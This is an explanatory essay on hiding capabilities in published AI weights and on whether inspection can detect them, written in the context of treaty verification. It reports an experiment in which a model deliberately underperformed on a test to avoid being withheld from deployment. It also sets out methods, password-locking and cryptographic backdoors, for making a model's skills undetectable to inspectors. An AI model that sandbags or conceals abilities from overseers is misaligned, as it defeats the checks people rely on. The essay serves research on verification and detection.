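# Deliberately hidden capabilities in published AI model weights, and whether inspection can find them

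## What it means to hide a capability in published weights

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over enormous quantities of text, until the model predicts that text well. Everything the trained model can do, from translating French to balancing a chemical equation, depends on their final values. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run, study and retrain the model. A model released this way is said to have open weights.

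A hidden capability is a skill that a model has but does not show under ordinary testing. Researchers have begun to ask what such skills would mean for international agreements that forbid certain dangerous abilities in AI models, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons. Publishing the weights seems the most open way for a state to show that it complies, because anyone can check them, but the check might miss a hidden skill. A state could perhaps publish a model that appears to lack a forbidden skill but still shows it when given a secret input that only a few people know.

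### What others can do with the file

A company that downloads a model can use it without sending its data to a third party, which NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, counts among the benefits of open weights. The company can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This takes little computing power compared with the original training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the European think tank CFG, warns that users can get past a model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

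Suppose a model fails chemistry questions unless the prompt contains a particular phrase. On a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scores 90 percent with the phrase and 25 percent without it, the score expected from guessing. An inspector who doesn't know the phrase might see only the lower score.

How much an inspector can learn about this model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the standard levels of access. Black-box testing means giving the model inputs and reading its outputs, with no other access. A black-box tester who sets the chemistry exam sees a score of 25 percent and has no particular reason to doubt it. Trying phrases until one works is hopeless because there are far too many possible inputs to search. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that black-box methods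 are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors, because testers have to guess which inputs are relevant.

White-box inspection gives the inspector full access to the model's weights and internal workings. They can watch the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a question, and calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the output. They can fine-tune the model on chemistry and see what happens to its score. They can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes one probe trained on true and false statements to recognise deception, and another trained on transcripts of models that researchers had told to underperform. An inspector could run either probe on the chemistry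 model while it gets answers wrong, and look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

Open weights give every inspector white-box access, but not what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, the source code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. A state can publish the weights and keep all of that to itself. An inspector then cannot search the training data for examples in which a strange phrase precedes good chemistry answers.

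### Bans on uses, behaviours and capabilities

Whether a hidden skill breaks a rule depends on what the rule forbids. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) classify legal prohibitions by their target. A use ban forbids a particular application of AI, whatever the system can do, while a capability ban forbids the ability itself, regardless of who holds the system or how they use it. They also include outcome bans, which forbid a specified harm and which authorities enforce through incident reports and liability. In the jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities.

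Campaigners for "red lines", meaning internationally agreed prohibitions on AI, add behaviour as a category between use and capability. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. A behaviour ban applies to what the model does when someone asks. One of the article's examples is a requirement that AI systems refuse every request for help with biological weapons, however the user words it.

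For the chemistry model the three rules come out very differently. Under a use ban, the authorities look for people who make something forbidden with the model's help. Under a behaviour ban, the inspector sends forbidden requests and checks that the model refuses, and a single helpful answer proves a breach. A model could hold a whole university's worth of chemistry and still comply. Under a capability ban it could not, because the skill breaks the rule even if nobody ever uses it. So only the capability ban obliges an inspector to establish that something is absent from the model. (A strict behaviour ban does contain a "never", and that is hard enough to test, but it is a claim about the model's conduct and leaves the skill alone.)

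In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider two ways a country could reassure its rivals. It could guarantee that its AI systems lack threatening capabilities, or that they have no propensity to use them. Patell and Guest note that anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes a model refuse. A guarantee about behaviour may be worth something for a model on a company's servers, but for published weights it holds only until someone fine-tunes the refusals away. Negotiators dealing with published weights therefore need a guarantee about capabilities.

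A capability's absence is much harder to prove than its presence. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, observe that a state can prove it has an AI capability by using it, much as it can prove it has a nuclear weapon by detonating one. To show that it lacks the capability, the state needs a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and the other side may still doubt it. Harack and colleagues therefore treat every test score as a lower bound. The chemistry model's score of 25 percent shows that it can do at least that well, but it might do better with another prompt.

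Patell and Guest expect dangerous skills to emerge as a by-product of general progress, so a developer who wanted a capable model without them would have to remove or suppress them deliberately. An honest state that obeyed a chemistry ban would therefore publish a model that is good at physics and biology but unusually bad at chemistry. A model with its chemistry skills locked would show the same gap. An inspector could not treat the gap itself as evidence of cheating, because complying with the ban also produces it.

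### Having a skill without showing it

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the skill themselves. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to paste a French dictionary into the prompt. On this account, a capability is hidden from a party if a prompt that brings it out exists and that party does not know it. A chemistry skill that a secret phrase unlocks is therefore hidden from an inspector who does not know the phrase, but not from the person who chose it.

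Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out skills that a model shows only after easy fine-tuning. That exclusion makes sense for a model behind a company's interface, where customers can only send prompts, but it suits open weights poorly because anyone can fine-tune them. A treaty would have to specify how much retraining an inspector may do before the resulting skill counts as taught instead of found, and the right limit is not obvious. If the chemistry model improves after ten worked examples, most people would say it already had the skill, but if it needs ten million, the inspector has probably taught it chemistry. Greenblatt and colleagues note that when other researchers fine-tune ordinary models, it is often unclear whether the training brings out a hidden skill or teaches it again.

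A backdoor is a change that someone plants in a model so that it acts differently when given a secret input, called the trigger. A password-locked model is one trained to perform a task poorly unless the prompt contains a password. The chemistry model is password-locked, and the phrase is both its password and its trigger. Researchers devised password-locked models as a test bed. They are one kind of model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a known flaw so they can try out detection methods on it. Krasheninnikov (2024) explains in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* that password-locked models are useful because the experimenter knows for certain that the skill is there, and so knows when an attempt to bring it out has failed. A fair test also includes benign models, which hide nothing and which the inspector should not flag.

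Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer may arrange it, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A model may also underperform on its own because doing well would work against some goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics, then told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

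The treaty problem mainly concerns capabilities that a developer hides. When a model's underperformance comes from its own reasoning, nobody holds a trigger that restores the capability, and the written reasoning may reveal what is happening. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that when developers train the underperformance in directly, an inspector cannot catch it by reading the model's reasoning, since the model does not need to reason about it. The paper also describes how a developer can hide a dangerous skill by accident, by trying to delete it with too shallow a method. So an inspector who finds suppressed chemistry skills in published weights has found a prohibited capability, but hasn't yet shown that anyone hid it on purpose.

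### Detecting, bringing out and removing

An inspector might have any of three jobs. Detection means deciding whether a model hides something. Elicitation means trying to bring out the best performance the model is capable of, whether by prompting or fine-tuning. Removal means treating the model so that nothing hidden survives, without finding out whether anything was there.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. An inspector's probe might flag the chemistry model as suspicious even though every attempt to improve its exam score fails. That would be detection without elicitation, and the accused state could reply that the probe was wrong. Elicitation can also succeed without detection. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that was holding back, but it sometimes raised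 the scores of benign models too, so a rising score was poor evidence of concealment. Detection can fail by missing a model that hides a capability or by flagging one that does not, while elicitation fails only when it does not bring out the full capability.

Whether an inspector needs to detect concealment or only elicit the capability depends on the inspector's purpose. A company that wants to know how dangerous its own model is can fine-tune it and then test it, and it hardly matters whether an earlier, lower score came from concealment or bad prompting. A treaty inspector does need to know, because a finding of concealment leads to an accusation. The AI Security Institute adds that detection matters even where elicitation works, because sandbagging in one place may indicate deceptive behaviour elsewhere.

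People use "removal" for opposite results. When Taylor and colleagues write of removing sandbagging, they mean removing the underperformance, which leaves a model that is openly good at chemistry. That serves a tester well, but a capability ban requires removing the chemistry ability itself, so that the phrase no longer unlocks anything. Even perfect removal changes only the inspector's copy. The state and everyone who had already downloaded the file still have the original.

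### A misread image and an unlocked skill

Much of the mathematical theory of backdoors deals with triggers that make a model give a wrong output. For example, an image classifier might read road signs correctly, but report a speed limit when an attacker adds a certain mark to a stop sign. The mistake benefits the attacker and harms whoever relies on the classifier. The chemistry model's backdoor instead unlocks a skill, and the person who types the phrase benefits from the model being right. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly distinguish their locked models, where a password releases an ability that the tester wants to see, from earlier work on backdoors, where the trigger sets off bad behaviour that the defender wants to prevent.

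The difference affects what the weights must contain. A classifier that reads a marked stop sign as a speed limit needs only its ordinary knowledge of signs and a learned response to the mark. A model that answers chemistry questions nobody wrote down in advance has to know the chemistry. An inspector may be able to bring out that knowledge by fine-tuning the model, whereas the classifier has no suppressed exam score to recover. Removal also achieves much more with the road signs, because a driver whose car runs a cleaned copy of the classifier is safe from the mark, whatever happens to other copies. Cleaning a copy of the chemistry model doesn't stop someone who has the original and the trigger from using the hidden capability.

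For this reason, a theorem about one case does not automatically apply to the other. A proof that no practical algorithm can detect a planted change in a classifier would not by itself show that a language model can contain a substantial body of chemistry that no one can bring out through further training. Similarly, a method that reliably cleans classifiers would not settle whether a state has kept a banned skill in a language model.

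Harack and colleagues describe the policy case, in which a state trains a model with forbidden capabilities, locks them behind a password that only it knows, and submits the model for inspection, expecting that no known evaluation will find them. If the state published the weights, anyone could inspect them, and it could not take them back. To succeed, the hidden skill would have to work well enough with the password to justify the risk. It would also have to stay hidden when inspectors who suspect that exact skill fine-tune the model on good examples of it, and when others study the activations with methods that do not exist yet.

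## The first proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable

Experiments can show only that a planted change survives today's inspection methods, but a mathematical proof can cover every method that runs in a practical amount of time, including methods nobody has thought of yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this kind for backdoors. Earlier researchers had called a backdoor undetectable when existing defences missed it, which led to a cycle of new backdoors and new detectors. The paper instead used the kind of definition that cryptographers use for codes and signatures.

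Their results concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, so the misread road sign matches this work much more closely than the locked chemistry model does.

### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or rejects a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests it on applications that the company has never seen. This reliably measures accuracy on ordinary customers, but a random sample will almost never include the rare inputs that trigger a planted change. The company could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service, telling customers how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank's classifier approves the loan.

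Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first replaces the honest training procedure and produces a classifier *h* and a secret key. The second takes any input *x* and the key, and produces a nearby input *x′* that the classifier puts in the opposite category. If the two categories are +1 and −1, then *h*(*x′*) = −*h*(*x*). "Nearby" means within a distance fixed in advance, measured, for example, by the number of entries that differ.

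Under this definition, the key only switches the model's output between two answers. A second version covers models that output a number between −1 and 1, and lets the key-holder push that number close to either end. Neither version covers a key that unlocks a skill.

### Undetectability as a guessing game

Suppose everyone knows the honest training procedure. A referee tosses a coin. On heads the referee runs the honest procedure, and on tails the backdoored one. The referee then gives the resulting model to an examiner, who has to say which it is. The examiner's advantage is the gap between two probabilities:

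advantage = | Pr(answers "backdoored" when the model is backdoored) − Pr(answers "backdoored" when the model is honest) |

An examiner who ignores the model has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The backdoor is undetectable if every examiner with a practical amount of computing time has a negligible advantage.

"Practical" and "negligible" have exact meanings here, in terms of a number *n* that grows with the size of the problem. An examiner's method is practical if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*⁵. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below each of 1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on. For example, an advantage of 1/2ⁿ is negligible. It halves every time *n* goes up by one, and at *n* = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An advantage of 1/*n*² is not negligible, although it is only one in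 a million at *n* = 1,000.

The difference shows when the examiner plays many rounds, each with a freshly trained model. With an advantage of 1 percent, the examiner guesses right 50.5 percent of the time. After 100,000 rounds that comes to about 50,500 correct guesses, which luck would rarely produce. With an advantage of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, the examiner would need something like 10⁷⁷ rounds to do visibly better than chance. (Not every published backdoor meets this standard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the theory to some deeper networks, and they show that a fast test has a small advantage against their own construction which shrinks as the network grows, but too slowly to count as negligible.)

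The game has two main versions. For black-box undetectability, the examiner can only query the model, while for white-box undetectability, the examiner receives all its weights and connections. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the examiner sees only statistics such as the error rate, but their theorems concern the two main versions.

White-box undetectability is very demanding because the examiner may run any program on the weights, including one that trains a probe or fine-tunes the model and tests it again, provided it finishes in practical time. If fine-tuning had a measurably different effect on backdoored and honest models, the examiner could use that difference to tell them apart. For the chemistry model, undetectability would mean that ten worked examples improve its exam score no more than they improve the score of a model that never learned chemistry.

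Undetectability also depends heavily on the honest procedure used for comparison, because a backdoored model has to look like something that procedure could have produced. If honest models are full of random-looking numbers, a pattern can be hidden among them, and both of the 2022 white-box results exploit this.

### Why the proofs need unsolved problems

An examiner with unlimited computing power could break these backdoors by searching for the key, so the proofs have to assume that some computations are out of reach. Cryptographers usually prove such claims by supposing that a fast, successful examiner exists, then showing how to build it into a program that quickly solves some famous problem. If researchers have looked for a fast solution to that problem for decades and found none, the examiner probably doesn't exist either.

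The problems these proofs rely on are probably hard, but nobody has proved it. Proving even the weakest of the assumptions would settle whether P equals NP, one of the best-known open questions in mathematics. So each theorem has the form "if this problem is hard, then this backdoor is undetectable". If someone found a fast method for solving the problem, the guarantee would no longer hold for any model that relied on it, including models published years before.

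A second gap between the theorems and any actual file of weights is that the theorems describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. They don't give a minimum network size for strong protection, so a particular network could be too small.

### Any classifier, if the examiner can only ask questions

The black-box theorem applies more widely. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature scheme has a secret key, which its owner uses to sign messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can forge a signature on a new message in practical time, even after seeing many genuine signatures. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them.

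Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The only requirement is that the inputs are long enough to carry a signature. The classifier can be any kind of model, not just a neural network, and the person who adds the backdoor doesn't need the training data.

The backdoored model gives the same outputs as the original unless its input contains a valid signature. To see a difference, an examiner without the secret key would have to forge one. The two models therefore give the same output on every input the examiner can come up with, and the backdoored one is just as accurate. The bank could test its loan classifier for years without finding the backdoor.

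Someone who reads the weights can look for the backdoor much more effectively, because the model must contain machinery for checking signatures and the proof does not disguise it. In *Lecture 16*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, Choi and Wu (2026) state that an adversary with the weights could inspect the checking circuit directly. Goldwasser and colleagues looked for ways to hide the checker. They describe one built as a four-layer network that looks more like the product of ordinary training, but they could not prove that it is undetectable. They also considered obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it, and concluded that the standard guarantee for obfuscated programs was too weak to give white-box undetectability on its own.

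Finding the checker does not let the inspector use it, however. Even with all the weights in hand, no practical method finds a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This is a proven case of detection without elicitation. The inspector could point to a part of the network that verifies signatures, which ordinary training has no reason to produce, but could never make the model misbehave in front of witnesses. In a dispute over a treaty I would expect the machinery alone to be fairly damning, since

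 the developer would have to explain why a loan classifier needs to verify signatures at all.

The signature backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone without the key can ask to see many altered inputs that trigger it and get no help in making a new one. This property only compares the backdoored classifier with the same classifier without the backdoor. Ordinary classifiers often have weak spots that small changes to the input can exploit, and adding a signature checker does not repair them. An outsider might still exploit those weak spots to flip some of the bank's decisions without using the backdoor.

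If the bank retrains the model a little to break any hidden backdoor, most natural versions of the signature backdoor will survive. More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network with yes-or-no outputs has a counterpart of similar size that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves completely unchanged, whatever the goal of the training. This is of limited use to someone who wants to avoid suspicion, because an inspector who fine-tuned the model and saw no weight change would know that something was odd. The paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive further training.

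### Random Fourier features

The first white-box theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. Each unit in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the input, adds a shift and computes the cosine of the result. The weights in that sum come at random from a bell curve, and training never alters them. It only decides how much each unit counts towards the final answer:

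*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) )

Here *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the random weights and shift of unit *i*, ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ is the weighted sum, and the *wᵢ* are the only numbers the network learns.

In an honest network of this type, the first layer contains random noise. In the backdoored network, it contains numbers that look like noise but follow a hidden pattern, which serves as the key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the key-holder can flip the classification of any input with a small change, as long as the trained network doesn't place inputs too close to the boundary between categories. They also prove that if certain lattice problems are hard, no practical examiner can tell the two networks apart.

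The examiner in this theorem sees a great deal: the architecture, all the weights, the training data, and even the random numbers that the trainer used. What stays out of sight is how the trainer came by those numbers. A state that published such a network could therefore hand over its training data as well without giving the backdoor away. The bank could even demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, and the company could supply one honestly, because it tampered only with the source of randomness. (Tampering with data labels is a weaker tool. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender who has the weights and enough labelled examples can reconstruct any trigger condition that an attacker installs through labels alone.)

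The theorem relies on a hard problem called continuous learning with errors. The problem involves two clouds of points in hundreds of dimensions. In the first, every coordinate is drawn from a bell curve. The second is the same except that along one secret direction its points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, like a stack of pancakes. Someone who knows the direction can see the layers at once, but anyone else has to find it among an enormous number of directions, and the cloud looks ordinary along nearly all of them.

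In the original form of the problem, each point *y* comes with a number *z* between 0 and 1. In one case *z* is random. In the other,

*z* = γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1)

so *z* gives the point's position along the secret direction *s*, stretched by a factor γ and blurred by a small error *e*, with the whole-number part thrown away. The task is to say which case it is. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang linked this in 2021 to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They showed that a fast method for the pancake problem would yield a fast quantum method for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice, however awkward. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the difficulty of problems like these, so the assumption is a respectable one.

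Under the theorem, the key-holder needs to alter only *d*^ε of an input's *d* entries, where ε can be any fixed positive number. With a million entries and ε = 1/3, that is 100 entries. Geometric arguments about natural weak spots in classifiers suggest changes of about √*d*, or 1,000. But the hidden problem shrinks along with the change. In this example it has only about 100 dimensions, and a theorem about ever-larger networks doesn't guarantee that a problem of that size is hard.

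A more serious weakness is that someone without the key can use the backdoor. The same change works on every input, so a person who sees one loan application before and after the alteration can copy it onto any other, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. Bogdanov and colleagues report a further problem, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A user who has never seen the key can find small changes that flip the answer, and can do so better than the key-holder. The 2022 analysis did not cover what such a user could achieve.

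This does not affect the proof that an examiner can't tell the two networks apart. But other people don't need the secret key to get the same result, so the backdoor gives its owner no advantage, and a state could not use it to reserve an ability for itself. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key-holder can achieve to what anyone else can, and they count a backdoor as meaningful only if the key-holder can achieve more.

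### Random ReLU networks

The second white-box result is for an even simpler network. It too has one hidden layer with random weights, but each unit is a ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network averages its units and compares the average with a threshold. Training sets only the threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a network could be a starting point for further training.

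The hardness assumption here concerns sparse principal component analysis. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which data varies most, and "sparse" means that this direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The examiner has to decide whether the random weights are spread evenly in all directions or slightly stretched along a secret sparse one.

The belief that this is hard comes from another puzzle, the planted clique problem. If a coin toss decides whether each pair in a population of a million people are friends, the largest group in which everyone is friends with everyone else will have about thirty members. Suppose someone then picks 100 people at random and makes them all friends. This group is far bigger than chance would produce, so a search through all possible groups would find it, but the search would take impossibly long. Researchers widely believe that no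 practical method can detect such a group when it is much smaller than the square root of the population, which here is 1,000. This is an assumption about typical cases, and the lattice assumption is easier to accept because it requires only that the worst cases be hard.

The result is also weaker than the one for Fourier features. The backdoor can only turn a negative classification into a positive one, and the paper only sketches the proof. The change to the input alters few entries, but under the conditions stated in the appendix it is longer than the input itself, which has length 1. A bank that checked the overall size of a change, and not just the number of altered entries, might well notice it.

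Both white-box results depend on a first layer of random weights that stay fixed during training. Developers of modern networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts every layer, and the finished weights no longer follow a distribution that anyone can write down. The proofs need such a distribution to define what an honest model looks like. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and propose as a next target a backdoor planted in the starting weights that survives training. Researchers have since extended the theory to some deeper networks, but *Lecture 17* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, still describes white-box undetectable backdoors as possible for "a limited class of models".

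### What happens to certificates of robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier err. Many researchers want to certify that a given classifier is robust, meaning that it has no adversarial examples within some distance of ordinary inputs, but undetectable backdoors make this much harder.

Suppose an ideal training procedure always produces robust classifiers, and a backdoor is undetectable relative to that procedure. In the backdoored classifiers, every input has an adversarial example. Any practical robustness test that passes 99 percent of the honest classifiers must also wrongly pass 99 percent of the backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount. Otherwise, an examiner could use the test to tell the two kinds apart.

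The argument applies to any certifier who can only query the model, because the signature backdoor exists for every training procedure, including those not yet invented. A certifier who has the weights can look for the signature checker and refuse the certificate. The argument applies to that certifier only if the backdoor is white-box undetectable, and the 2022 paper constructs such backdoors only for the two random-feature networks.

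At least for Fourier features, if a user without the key can find small changes that flip a backdoored network's answers, the same search must also work on honest networks, because otherwise it would distinguish the two. The honest networks are therefore not robust to changes of that size, and a certifier would be right to refuse all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe undetectable backdoors as a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. That description is fully justified for certifiers who can only query a network, but these two constructions establish much less for certifiers who can read the weights.

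A certifier can also use methods that neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, or check how the model was trained. If a trusted party supplies the random numbers, and the company proves that it used them in the agreed algorithm, the company cannot plant the white-box backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof suits a customer who is only buying computing power. When the customer is also paying for expertise, the company chooses how to train the model, and there may be no agreed algorithm to check. A state that publishes a model from its own laboratories makes all the training choices itself.

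## Whether the proofs reach deep networks and language models

Both white-box backdoors from 2022 are in networks with a single hidden layer of random numbers, and no published language model has a similar structure. Researchers have since extended the theory towards larger models in two ways. The first covers any network, including a language model, but requires the developer to scramble it before release. The second leaves the network readable and allows many trained layers, as long as the first layer stays random.

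### Scrambling a whole network

If nobody looks inside a model, a developer can easily add a secret password by writing in a check for it and an instruction for what to do when it appears. But an inspector with the weights can find the check and read the password from it. To prevent this, the developer would have to obfuscate the whole program.

Ideally, an obfuscated program would reveal nothing beyond its outputs. Researchers proved in 2001 that this is impossible in general. In *Obfuscation*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) explains that having the code always gives you something extra, because you can at least run the program on its own code. Cryptographers settled for a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, someone given an obfuscated version of one should have no practical way to tell which of the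 two it was. For example, one program might compute (*a* + *b*)² and the other *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*².

This guarantee covers only pairs of programs that behave identically, and a backdoored model behaves differently from an honest one when the trigger appears. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets around this problem by assuming that every developer obfuscates their model before release, to protect trade secrets and private training data. The inspector then has to tell an obfuscated honest model from an obfuscated backdoored one.

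The proof compares the honest and backdoored models with an imaginary third model, which has an extra branch that no input can reach. This third model behaves exactly like the honest one, so the obfuscation hides the difference between them. The backdoored model has the same branch, but an input with the right key can reach it. An examiner could tell these two branches apart only by distinguishing truly random numbers from the output of a good random number generator, which cryptographers believe is impractical. The examiner therefore can't tell the third model from either real one, and so can't tell the real ones apart.

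The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. It covers any trained network whose output changes at a limited rate as its input changes. The key-holder can make a tiny change to each entry of an input and push the output almost exactly to a value chosen in advance. Unlike the Fourier-feature backdoor, this one is non-replicable, meaning outsiders cannot copy it.

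### A second model behind the trigger

Kalavasis and colleagues also prove a version for language models, which is closer to the locked chemistry model than any other theorem discussed here. The backdoored file contains two language models, one that answers ordinary prompts and one that answers prompts carrying a hidden code. The paper's examples are of malicious behaviour, such as altering a student's academic record, but the definition allows the second model to have any capability, including skill in chemistry.

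On a triggered prompt, the output is exactly what the second model would have produced. Without the code, no practical examiner who has all the weights can tell the file from a scrambled honest model, even by fine-tuning it on chemistry questions and testing it again.

The language-model theorem also assumes that a code can be concealed in a prompt that still reads normally. Kalavasis and colleagues don't construct a method for doing this. They also give up the protection against copying, so someone who intercepts one triggered prompt might be able to make another, and the owner would have to be careful about where they used such prompts. Indistinguishability obfuscation only hides the difference between programs of equal size, so an honest developer would have to pad their model until it was as large as a file containing two models.

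### What obfuscation costs

In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions that cryptographers consider natural. But Vitalik writes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) that the mainstream schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run.

A newer scheme is much faster but still far too slow to use. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate in *Diamond iO* that they made one step of the process at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster. That step now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total time, so speeding it up further would not help. The scheme also relies on a new assumption that other cryptographers have had little time to attack. Vitalik thinks a few more optimisations might make it feasible for some uses.

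People have managed to obfuscate only tiny programs. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter about a team trying to build working tools, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit has four bits of input, a table with sixteen rows would do the same job. A prompt of a few hundred words is thousands of bits long, and the language model that processes it has billions of weights. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical.

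Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in this theorem must contain obfuscated circuits, and they consider such models contrived. More efficient obfuscation would not resolve this objection. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by comparison with Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes in a form that computers can run but people can hardly read. A company could similarly publish an obfuscated model that customers could run on their own machines, learning no more than they would from querying it.

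That defence works reasonably well for a commercial product but badly for open weights, because people download those to study and retrain them, and obfuscation is meant to prevent study. The theorem also compares obfuscated models only with each other. An obfuscated model would stand out immediately among ordinary published ones. An inspector would know that the developer had hidden something, but not whether it was a trade secret or a chemistry capability.

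### Noticing a backdoor and setting it off

The backdoors described so far cover every combination of what an inspector with the weights can notice and what they can trigger.

| Backdoor | Can an inspector with the weights notice it? | Can an inspector trigger it without being given the key? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Password check written openly into the program | Yes | Yes |
| Signature checker in a classifier (2022) | Yes | No |
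| Fourier-feature network (2022) | No | Yes |
| Obfuscated classifier (Kalavasis and colleagues) | No | No |

Each "no" means no practical method works if the relevant cryptographic assumptions hold. The "yes" for triggering the Fourier-feature network means an outsider can flip its answers at least as well as the key-holder can.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) presents a backdoor for language models that, as Kaneko describes it, puts the trigger check directly into the weights. "Unelicitable" means that nobody can set off the backdoor without the key. Whether an inspector would notice the check is a separate question.

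An inspector might find a lock like this in a published language model and be unable to open it. The lock would show that someone holds a key, but not what the key does. It could even have an innocent explanation. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use their own backdoor to prove ownership, since only the person who trained the model could demonstrate the hidden behaviour. An inspector enforcing a ban on chemistry skills would therefore have a reason to suspect the model but no evidence that it has those skills.

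### Many trained layers after a random one

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa avoid obfuscation. Their July 2026 result covers deep networks whose weights anyone can read, but the networks must satisfy three constraints.

- **A frozen random first layer.** This layer turns *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m* of weighted sums. The weights come from a bell curve and training never changes them. A developer could have a good reason to want this, because random compression roughly preserves the distances between inputs while making the rest of the network smaller.
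- **Later layers that keep distances in proportion.** If two points enter these layers a distance *s* apart, they must come out between *αs* and *βs* apart, for some fixed positive *α* and *β*. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz, and the ratio *β*/*α* is its distortion. The developer can train these layers in any way that respects the limit.
- **Whole-number inputs from a limited range.** Image files already satisfy this, since they usually store brightness as a number from 0 to 255, and text consists of discrete symbols too.

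The backdoor gives its owner colliding pairs, which are two different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Formally, *x* and *x′* collide at level *δ* if

‖*M*(*x′*) − *M*(*x*)‖ ≤ *δ*

where *M* is the network and the bars measure distance. In the road-sign example, the attacker made a small change that moved the output a long way. Here a comparatively large change to the input barely moves the output. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that someone could use such pairs to plant false matches or cause missed ones in a sensitive system.

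The owner can use the key to produce, for any input, a second input that closely collides with it. No one without the key has a practical way to find even one pair that collides nearly as closely.

Their main result, Theorem 7, says that every efficient training procedure for these networks has a backdoored counterpart. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it gives two bounds:

distance between honest and backdoored networks ≤ √(*m*/*n*)

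backdoor strength ≥ 2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × distortion)

A strength of 1,000 means that the closest pair an outsider can find is 1,000 times further apart than the key-holder's pair. The two training procedures differ only in how they generate the random numbers for the first layer.

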